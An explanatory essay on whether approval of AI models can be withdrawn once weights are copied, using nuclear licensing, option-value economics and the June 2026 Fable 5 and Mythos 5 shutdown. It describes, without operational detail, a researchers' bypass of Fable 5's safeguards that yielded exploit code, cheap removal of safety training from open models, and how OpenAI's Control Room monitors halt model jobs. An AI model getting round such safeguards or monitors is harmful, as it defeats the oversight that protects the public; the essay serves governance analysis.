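# Revocable approval and AI models that can be copied

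## What withdrawing approval requires, and what model weights are

Staged approval licenses hazardous technology in steps. An authority permits an early or limited activity, examines the evidence it produces, and only then permits the next. If later monitoring reveals a problem, the authority can suspend or end the permission. A permission that depends on stated conditions is a conditional licence. Nuclear regulators grant such licences for power plants and waste stores, and medicines agencies follow a similar pattern when a drug moves from small trials to general sale.

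Some people who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) want a similar ladder for AI models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for example, proposes tiers of release in which a developer's freedom to publish a model depends on demonstrated safety and on the context of use. It is less clear whether approval could be withdrawn under such a system. A nuclear plant stays where its owner built it, but an AI model is a set of computer files that anyone who has them can copy, so an authority that withdraws its approval may be unable to find every copy.

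### Staged approval at a fixed site

Finland's Onkalo repository will hold used nuclear fuel in tunnels 400 to 450 metres below Olkiluoto. The government gave the waste company Posiva a construction licence in 2015. One of the conditions was that, before applying for an operating licence, Posiva analyse whether it could retrieve the fuel (World Nuclear News, *Licence granted for Finnish used fuel repository*). Posiva received the operating licence in October 2026, and it runs to the end of 2070 (Demokraatti, *Posivalle vihreää valoa*, 2026). Posiva still may not start until the radiation safety authority, STUK, has inspected the plant, and it must give STUK a new safety assessment within ten years (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). Disposal should continue into the 2120s. Posiva will then close the tunnels, and the State will take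 over responsibility for the fuel and the essential records.

The United States wrote comparable rules for its proposed repository at Yucca Mountain, set out in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The operator needs separate permissions to build the site, to receive waste and to close the site permanently. Unless the licence already allows it, the operator must also get a licence amendment before any action that would make the waste irretrievable, so the regulator decides again just before the irreversible step.

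Suppose that in 2050 instruments at Onkalo show water reaching the canisters, and the government cancels the licence. For the cancellation to make anyone safer, four things have to be in place:

1. A known holder. The government knows that Posiva has the fuel. Under the Nuclear Energy Act, whose text is on Finlex, the Finnish statute database, a company that loses its licence keeps its safety duties.
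2. A known location. The fuel sits in canisters in one set of tunnels, and Posiva keeps records of it.
3. Continued observation. Inspectors can visit the site, learn of trouble there and check afterwards that Posiva obeyed the order.
4. An act that stops use. Posiva can stop lowering canisters, and at great expense it could bring buried ones back up.

No nuclear statute lists these four requirements together, but each supports the others. An authority must know who holds the material to send them an order, and must keep track of the material to tell whether the order worked.

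### Revocation and recall

Revocation is the legal act of withdrawing permission. Recall means that use of the product stops in practice, because its holders return or delete it or somebody disables it. The two often happen together, so they are easy to confuse.

A rule in the eCFR for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a waste repository in New Mexico, separates revoking approval from removing what was approved. The Environmental Protection Agency may revoke the site's certification by issuing a regulation. The Department of Energy must then retrieve the waste already underground, "to the extent practicable". Retrieval would require miners, machinery and somewhere else to put the waste, and the drafters evidently allowed for the chance that some of it would stay underground.

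### What model weights are

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that uses them. During training, a developer's computers start with more or less arbitrary weights, run the model on enormous amounts of text or images, and adjust the weights a little after each batch to improve the outputs. When training ends, the developer saves the weights to disk. To use the model, a computer loads the weights into memory, converts the user's request into numbers, combines those with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result into a reply.

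The size of the file is the number of weights times the storage each one takes. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives as the minimum memory for loading the model at its original precision. Rounding each weight to one byte halves the file size. The paper puts DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 1.3 terabytes. An ordinary external hard drive can hold either model. A one-gigabit-per-second connection, common in offices and universities, can move 810 gigabytes in a little under two hours.

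The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who copies the finished file pays only for disk space and bandwidth. The copy is identical to the original, so it can be copied again with no loss of quality.

Copying also leaves the original in place. The Yucca Mountain rules require a programme of material control and accounting, which can reveal a theft because a stolen canister would be missing from the count. A developer that counted its weight files after a theft would find them all still there, so it has to detect the copying itself, using records of who opened the files and what left the network.

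Anyone who has the weights and the short program can run the model without the developer. Solaiman and colleagues describe a model that runs on its user's own hardware as having no external dependencies. The user can keep the same version for as long as they like, retrain it freely, and use it without sending data to anyone. A hospital with confidential records has good reason to want such a model. Solaiman and colleagues also note that outsiders can monitor it poorly or not at all.

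Hardware limits who can use a copy. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B at full precision took at least eleven Nvidia H100 processors. They put the initial cost of the processors at $300,000 or more, or about $200,000 at the lower precision. Few individuals will spend that, but users can rent the machines by the hour, and some of DeepSeek's smaller models run on a personal computer. The cost reduces the number of people who hold the largest models, but it doesn't help any authority identify them.

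### Three states of custody

Custody means who holds working copies of the weights and how well they guard them. Users reach a hosted model over a network, while the developer or its cloud partners keep the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Weights can also be stolen. Whether weights are hosted, published or stolen greatly affects how well the four requirements for withdrawal can be met.

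| What withdrawal needs | Hosted | Published | Stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known holder | Yes: the developer and its cloud partners | Only holders who make themselves known | The developer, but usually not the thief |
| A known location | Yes: the data centres that run the model | No | Only for the developer's own copies |
| Continued observation | Yes: every request passes through the host | Only where a holder allows it | Only for the developer's own copies |
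| An act that stops use | Yes: the host switches the model off | None that reaches every copy | None that reaches the thief's copy |

Some companies that host a model offer it only through their own app, others let customers' software send it requests, and a few let customers adapt it by further training on the company's machines. In each case the weights stay on the company's machines. Toh and Jain (2026), who want to keep the most capable models off public download sites, list what the host can therefore do in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*: watch how people use the model, limit the rate of requests, spot abnormal activity, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards and discontinue the model altogether. The list supports their position, but it describes ordinary administration of an online service. In June 2026 two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went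 out of service in this way. Users of a discontinued model keep only its past outputs, though a rival may already have used its outputs to train another model, a practice called distillation.

Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses each of those powers over every downloaded copy. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), people can copy the weights, modify them, run them on their own servers or pass them on, all without the developer being able to see it. Many will produce derivatives, which are models made by further training or editing the published weights. A regulator looking for the model it approved would then also have to look for derivatives that behave differently and have other names.

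After a model's weights are published, investigators still have a limited ability to observe copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes techniques for inferring which base model a derivative descends from, and others for marking the weights so that an investigator can recognise a copy even after changes. Both make anonymous misuse harder, but someone who makes some effort can defeat them. They also require a suspect model to examine, so they can't detect a copy on a private machine that nobody outside has seen.

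The same framework mentions a middle option, in which the developer gives the weights only to approved researchers. The developer starts with a complete list of who has the weights, but the file is as easy to copy as any other. The list stays complete only as long as everyone on it keeps the file secure and follows the terms.

After a theft, the developer is still a known holder with known data centres and will probably obey an order to switch the model off, but the thief will not. Bengio and colleagues point out that thieves would escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push legitimate developers towards caution. Thieves could also strip the safeguards from the most capable models, since closed models are on average stronger than open-weight ones. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. However, they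 cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers, and they judge that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years. A thief has a motive to keep the weights secret, which may limit the number of copies. Even so, revoking approval after a theft would take the model away from customers who had obeyed the rules, while the thief could keep using it.

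### Why publication is irreversible

Bengio and colleagues state that sharing model weights is irreversible, because once the public can download them, nobody can recall all the existing copies. This claim needs little experimental support, since weights are files and files can be copied. Their report makes no policy recommendations and discusses the advantages of open weights at length. These include research by people who could never afford to train a large model, versions for languages that big companies neglect, and outside scrutiny that may find flaws the developer missed. For models too weak to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these benefits may outweigh the added risk of release.

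*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes the same point, saying that open-weight release "cannot be revoked". A government could revoke the permission to publish at any time, but it could not recall the copies.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a partial remedy. Most people who want an open-weight model download it from a large hosting platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub, and the platform can take the files down. This is a significant barrier for casual users, including casual misusers, who may not know where else to look. It does much less to stop a motivated person, because by then someone may have posted the files on another site, and others may have saved them on their own disks. The takedown doesn't affect those copies. How much it achieves therefore depends heavily on timing. It might remove nearly every copy in the first hour after an accidental upload, but a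 year later copies could be anywhere.

The paper also describes a second loss, the ability to fix a flaw for every user, which matters even when nobody wants the model withdrawn. If researchers discover a flaw in a hosted model, such as a form of request that gets round its safeguards, the host can install a fix on its own machines and protect every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't guarantee that users will adopt it. Companies that have built the old version into their products inherit the flaw, and may leave it there because replacing a working component takes time and money. A person who downloaded the model because of the flaw will keep the old file.

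## The argument that copying defeats staged approval

An authority that can take a product back can approve it on thinner evidence than one that can't. Toh and Jain, *Beyond the Binary* and others rely on this difference when they warn against publishing the weights of the most capable models. In steps, the argument runs:

1. An authority that approves in stages accepts incomplete evidence at each stage because it can undo a mistake later.
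2. To undo a mistake, it must achieve recall. Revoking the permission is not enough.
3. To recall an AI model, the authority needs every working copy of the weights to be in the custody of someone who will obey its orders.
4. Publication or theft ends that custody.
5. So before it approves a model whose weights may spread, the authority needs the evidence it would demand for a permanent decision.

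People on both sides of the debate about open weights accept the fourth step, but they disagree about what follows from it. More than 230 companies and organisations conceded it in July 2026 when they signed Microsoft's open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Three days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, accepted it too and added that the company had never asked for a ban. In *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, who supports open weights, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release.

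The first step is slightly too strong. An authority that can't undo anything can still gain from approving in stages, provided it can stop. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology whose scale can rise or hold steady but never fall. The firm and the regulator learn about its dangers as its use grows and as time passes. Whatever the firm privately knows or wants, the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Limiting the scale now preserves the option of not expanding further later. Likewise, an order to stop work at Onkalo would be useful even if no canister were ever retrieved.

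Once a developer publishes a model, the authority can neither stop nor recall it. The authority can still refuse permission for the developer's next, more capable model, which limits later mistakes but doesn't undo the mistake of approving this one.

### Option value

The case for judging irreversible choices more strictly comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied development projects whose environmental costs are uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers led to the warning that a planner who replaces each uncertain future value with its average before comparing options will take irreversible steps too often.

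A forest example in the OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows why. A planner can clear a forest for farming now, or leave it for one period and then decide. Nobody knows whether the forest contains something of great value, such as useful genetic material. In the OECD's figures, keeping the forest is worth 320 if it contains something of great value and 60 if it doesn't, while waiting and then clearing it is worth 140 either way.

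Suppose the two cases are equally likely. If the planner had to commit today to keeping the forest forever, the expected value would be 190, the average of 320 and 60. A planner who waits can keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one, which raises the expected value to 230, the average of 320 and 140. The extra 40 is the option value, the gain from choosing after learning the facts. The planner should therefore clear the forest today only if doing so is worth more than 230, rather than the 190 that an ordinary comparison of averages would give as the threshold.

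Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Let K be the value of keeping the forest and C the value of clearing it later, both uncertain today, and let E stand for an expected value:

option value = E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C])

The first term applies to a planner who chooses after learning K and C, and the second to one who must choose beforehand. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns nothing useful can still make the choice they would have made anyway. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, so even a planner who cares only about averages should count it.

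If the planner learns nothing by waiting, though, the option value is zero. Even a positive option value doesn't rule out acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's own statement that an irreversible action may still be the right one. Irreversibility generally lowers the net benefit of acting, and the planner then weighs benefits against costs as usual. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

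Publishing an AI model's weights is like clearing the forest, and hosting the model is like leaving the forest standing. Hosting has an advantage over leaving the forest standing, because people can use the model while the authority waits.

The importance of that advantage depends on how people learn about harm. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives without development from information that only development can provide. Biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down, but an oil company has to drill to learn whether a site holds oil. When only development can provide the information, the case for some development is stronger.

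Economists who write about AI disagree on the same point. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about AI's dangers as time passes, however little anyone uses it. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that society learns about harms only by using AI. In Gans's model, if adoption is reversible, full adoption may be the best choice even for a regulator who expects a loss at first, because the regulator will learn from use whether to continue. If adoption is irreversible, the same regulator should adopt AI only a little or not at all.

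Hosting a model lets an authority learn from its use without a permanent commitment. Starting with limited use and watching the results is harder with published weights, because a developer can't publish just part of a model. At most, it can publish a smaller model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

A clean record in a hosted trial also leaves some questions about publication unanswered, because the trial tests the model with its safeguards on. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which researchers stripped the safety training from open models for a few hundred dollars or less, and conclude that people can learn little about a model's derivatives by evaluating the original.

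### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented. They show how much recall can change a decision, and they describe no real model.

Suppose a model is harmful with probability p and otherwise safe. A safe model yields a benefit of 1 a year for ten years. A harmful one yields no benefit and causes 30 a year in harm until someone stops it or the ten years run out. In each year of harm, monitoring has a 0.5 chance of detecting the problem. If recall works, detection ends the harm at the end of that year.

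A harmful model always gets through its first year. It reaches a second with probability 0.5, a third with probability 0.25, and so on. With recall, the expected number of harmful years is

1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁹ = (1 − 0.5¹⁰) / 0.5 ≈ 2.0

Without recall, monitoring may still detect the harm but nothing ends it, so the number is 10. Call the expected number of harmful years N. Approval pays when the expected benefit, 10(1 − p), exceeds the expected harm, 30Np. Rearranged, that is

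p < 10 / (10 + 30N)

| Situation | Expected harmful years (N) | Approval pays when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, and recall works | 2.0 | 14.3% |
| Hosted, with a 20% chance that a copy is already out | 3.6 | 8.5% |
| Hosted, but monitoring detects harm with only a 0.1 chance each year | 6.5 | 4.9% |
| Published | 10 | 3.2% |

The authority can accept a risk more than four times as high for a securely hosted model as for a published one. For a model that might leak, an 80% chance of 2.0 harmful years and a 20% chance of 10 give an average of 3.6.

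That result also shows that the argument's conclusion is too broad. "A model whose weights may spread" covers both a model that its developer is about to publish and a hosted one that a thief might copy. Only the first has to meet the full standard for a permanent decision. For a hosted model, the standard should tighten as the chance of theft rises, so good security at the data centre allows the authority to be more lenient, as does good monitoring. With a 0.1 chance of detection each year, even a working power of recall hardly helps, because the authority seldom learns in time that a recall is needed.

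Hosting a model for a while can also bring it within the limit for publication. Suppose a model's p starts at 10%, about three times the limit of 3.2%. If a harmful model has a 50% chance of being detected each year, one clean year lowers p to about 5.3% and a second lowers it to 2.7%. The limit is still 3.2%, because the remaining benefits and harms have shrunk in proportion, so p is now below it. This works only if monitoring the hosted version would have caught the kind of harm that the published version might do, which Toh and Jain's point about derivatives gives reason to doubt.

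### When recall comes too late

The calculation assumes that harm builds up year by year. Suppose instead that a harmful model does all 300 units of damage in a single event during its first year, before monitoring has reported anything. Recall then prevents none of the damage, and the limit for a hosted model drops to 3.2%, the same as for a published one. Hosting may still make the event less likely, for instance because the host can block dangerous requests. But the authority can't accept weak evidence just because it can switch the model off later.

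This result depends more on the lack of warning than on the suddenness of the catastrophe. If the event is equally likely to fall in any of the ten years, and in each year before it monitoring has an even chance of detecting signs of danger and prompting a recall, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is about 20%. Expected harm from a harmful model falls from 300 to about 60, and the limit returns to 14%. So for catastrophic risks, an authority would want to know whether failed attempts or smaller accidents are likely to precede the disaster, and whether the host would notice them.

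Recall also loses value when someone else will soon publish an equivalent model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November update, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If an equally harmful open model will arrive after one year whatever the authority does, recalling the hosted model at that point prevents no harm. If we count only the benefit and harm that the hosted model adds, its limit also falls to 3.2%.

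*Responsibility follows control* includes this concern in its test for blocking a release. A government would need clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than move access to another country. As of July 2026, the essay's author had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had met the first condition, but thought one eventually would. In the Anthropic statement, Amodei responds to the same difficulty by proposing mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei accepts that this testing would have to be global to be effective, and would therefore need China's agreement.

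### What withholding costs

The calculation so far assumes that the published model brings the same benefit as the hosted one. Supporters of open weights would reject that assumption, and the limits change if they are right. At p = 5%, the hosted model has an expected benefit of 9.5 and an expected harm of 3.0, for a net value of 6.5. The published model has the same expected benefit but an expected harm of 15, for a net loss of 5.5. To match the hosted model, the published one would need a yearly benefit of about 2.3, or about 1.24 if p were 1%. Two people who agree about the benefits of openness could therefore still disagree about a particular release because they disagree about p.

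Could openness more than double the benefit? Microsoft and the other signers argue that open weights let organisations adapt models to their own work, keep control of their data, avoid being tied to one supplier and pay less. They add that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* similarly argues that closed models' safeguards can stop people from using them to find and patch security holes.

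Amodei agrees about access, customers' control and, in at least some uses, competition, but doubts that wide access favours defenders. The Anthropic statement gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence would take years. None of them offers a measurement that would show whether the right multiple is 1.2 or 3. Many of the signers build on open models or sell the computing that runs them, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome.

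Refusal also causes irreversible losses. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. If an authority holds a model back for three years and then allows publication, nobody gets back those three years of use. In the example, refusing publication at p = 5% avoids an expected loss of 5.5, but in nineteen cases out of twenty the refused model was safe, and the public has given up a benefit of 10 unless a hosted version takes its place.

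Delay can also mean losing an opportunity altogether, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post on this style of reasoning, notes. If a developer holds back a model that finds software flaws until attackers have one just as good, publishing it will no longer give defenders a head start.

However, the authority can end these losses whenever it changes its mind, whereas it cannot reverse a mistaken release.

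### What remains after a hosted model goes off

The 14% limit is calculated as if recall of a hosted model were complete. In practice, a shutdown ends new use but leaves past outputs and any distilled models in place. For instance, software the model wrote keeps running. Rivals also keep whatever they learned about building such a system. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats all research and development as irreversible because people who have learned to build bombs, for example, will always know how.

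Habits may be as hard to reverse as knowledge. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, where it may be impossible to roll back the use of a language model such as ChatGPT once pupils and teachers rely on it, even after it becomes clear that it harms learning. If a fifth of the yearly harm continues after a shutdown, the expected total in the illustrative calculation rises to 3.6 harmful years and the limit falls to 8.5%, the same as with a 20% chance of a leaked copy.

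Dependence also affects whether the authority will order a shutdown. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that a regulator may lose the incentive to carry out its announced policy as a technology grows. Switching off a model with a thousand users is an annoyance to them, but once hospitals and payroll offices run on the model, the shutdown itself does harm. A company that fears a shutdown therefore has a reason to sign up such customers quickly.

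## The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown: recalling a hosted model in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two hosted models three days after their release. Eighteen days later the government dropped its restrictions, and the models returned. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. The recall worked technically within hours, but the government's legal authority to order it was shaky, and by Anthropic's account its reasons were too.

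### From release to restoration

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was meant for the general public and had strict safeguards, including classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. No federal law required a licence for either release, although Anthropic had worked with government testers on Fable 5's safeguards beforehand.

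By 12 June the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round those safeguards. Accounts differ about what it did next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (cited in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic mentions no such request in its public accounts of 12 and 30 June.

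At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department cited national security and ordered it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed in service.

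Two weeks of testing and negotiation followed. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving more American and foreign partners access to Mythos 5, even though Commerce had lifted the licence requirement.

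### A licence requirement for one company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. Under these rules, the bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation would need. Rozenshtein notes that the bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

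Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* reported that Anthropic could apply for licences through the bureau's usual online portal and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement would last until the bureau changed or ended it in another letter.

Anthropic had released the models without a licence because it hadn't needed one. The letter introduced a licence requirement, and Anthropic had to stop because it had no licence. Strictly speaking, Commerce revoked nothing, but the effect on users was the same as revocation.

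Commerce cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence uses, and users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the second an odd basis for an order covering every foreign national, and adds that Commerce didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

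The larger legal dispute is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The letter covered both sending the models out of the country and "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Using Fable 5 doesn't obviously involve either, since the weights stay with the host. According to Tech Policy Press, users abroad gain access to a capability rather than possession of the technology.

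Past practice mostly weighs against Commerce's position. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to it. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that the existing rules had not traditionally covered such use.

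The Harvard Law Review essay expects Commerce to argue that access to Fable 5 may give away the technology after all, because a foreign company could train its own model on Fable 5's replies, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay responds that the rules exclude the running version of ordinary software from deemed exports, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it through slow and difficult work.

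Commerce might instead argue that some of the replies are exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this could cover a reply that helps someone build software for cyberattacks. But in its letter Commerce named the two models, not any particular kind of reply. To justify stopping all foreign access on this ground, it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards alone could not stop the dangerous replies.

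On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order. Commerce lifted the requirement a week later.

Export law fits a model's weights much better than it fits access to the model. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself, although the Trump administration had rescinded the one rule that put them on the control list. A control on the weights alone would not have affected Fable 5's ordinary users, who never receive them, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff. A host can end access in an evening, but the government may lack the authority under export law to order it to do so. The government has a stronger claim to control weights, though it can't recall them once a developer has published them.

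### The bypass and the repair

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the fullest public account of the report and the repair, but Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that the danger was small.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (an open-weight predecessor of Kimi K3), found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the much older Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

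The result for Kimi K2.7 matters most for recall because anyone could already run that model privately, so switching off Fable 5 could not take this particular ability away from an attacker. In the illustrative calculation, recalling a hosted model prevents no harm once an equally harmful open model is available, and according to Anthropic's evidence, one already was on 12 June.

The government may have been worried about more than those few vulnerabilities, though. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If the bypass, or a variation on it, had unlocked those abilities in Fable 5, attackers could not have got the same help from Kimi K2.7. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a prompt that unblocks a whole class of harmful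 behaviour. Sacks, however, described the episode as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the more specific evidence, but it covers only what the researchers demonstrated, and a more determined attacker might have unlocked more.

To fix the flaw, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the reply may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure does not measure protection against other techniques. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

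The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but their view is public only in Anthropic's paraphrase. If they did think this of the old version, the department's own experts gave little support to the suspension.

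### How the steps matched staged approval

Nobody had designed a licensing system for Fable 5, but the government and Anthropic went through most of the steps that one would contain.

| Step | What happened | Why it needed central custody |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Anthropic switched off both models on 12 June | Users had no copies of their own to keep running |
| Correction | Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 before its return | The classifier runs on the host's side, where users can't remove it |
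| Retest | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | Users would get the version that CAISI had tested |
| Partial permission | Over 100 US organisations regained Mythos 5 from 26 June | The host could admit approved customers and keep everyone else out |
| Full permission | Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July | The host could restore service and still stop it again later |

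The partial permission covered Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public still had no access to Fable 5. For those few days the government was evidently relying more on who the users were than on what the model would refuse to do. It could do that only because the approved organisations could use the model but did not receive its weights. If Anthropic had sent out the weights, any of the hundred organisations could have leaked them, and the government would have had to trust each one's security as well as its intentions.

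Although Anthropic hosted the models, it couldn't limit the suspension to the foreign nationals Commerce had restricted. It could identify its customers' accounts but not their citizenship, so American users lost access too. A licence that depends on who uses a model requires the host to check identities in advance. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that their own software presents the same difficulty. An internal tool might automatically send requests to a restricted model on behalf of a foreign employee who never logs in to Anthropic's service.

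As part of its monitoring, Anthropic had required itself to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, and it acknowledged that this was hurting customer goodwill.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

Anthropic took hours to switch off its models. In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system that tracks its own research jobs, such as training runs and evaluations, and can halt them much faster. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

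*OpenAI部署AI"控制室"* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how Control Room stops a job. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they can raise an alarm or pause the job directly by sending its identification number to Control Room. When the job next tries to run the model, the machines that run it check whether the job still has permission, and block it if Control Room has marked it as stopped. The 35-second delay occurs because the machines keep a temporary record of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the machines block all the jobs it covers until it is working again.

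Like Anthropic's shutdown, Control Room depends entirely on the company having custody of the model. Anyone who has downloaded a model can run it on machines that don't require Control Room's permission. The system also covers research inside OpenAI. The company says its public services have a more centralised design and a separate way to take models down.

The 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitoring model decides to stop the job. In June, it took more than two weeks to decide whether the bypass was dangerous, repair it and agree that the repair was good enough. A faster switch would have saved a few hours at the start. Such a switch can be very valuable when a model is causing harm every minute, but it doesn't help officials settle a disagreement about whether harm is likely.

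### The charge of arbitrariness

Commerce had published no standard for how serious a bypass must be before the government intervenes. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence by the time of the shutdown. The company suspects that no developer can make a model immune to narrow bypasses, so it objected that a general policy of recalling models over one of them would halt essentially all new releases by leading developers.

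Anthropic's relationship with the administration made people more suspicious of the June order. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the same administration, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security.

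Rozenshtein, writing on 15 June, noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that by 1 July the government had extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. That makes a vendetta against one company a less convincing explanation, though developers still can't tell from it what standard they have to meet.

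Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the letter before a House committee in July. As S&P Global (2026) reported, he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House first. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but Kessler said letters of this kind don't need their approval. The bureau can therefore impose a licence requirement with less outside review than it needs to grant a licence.

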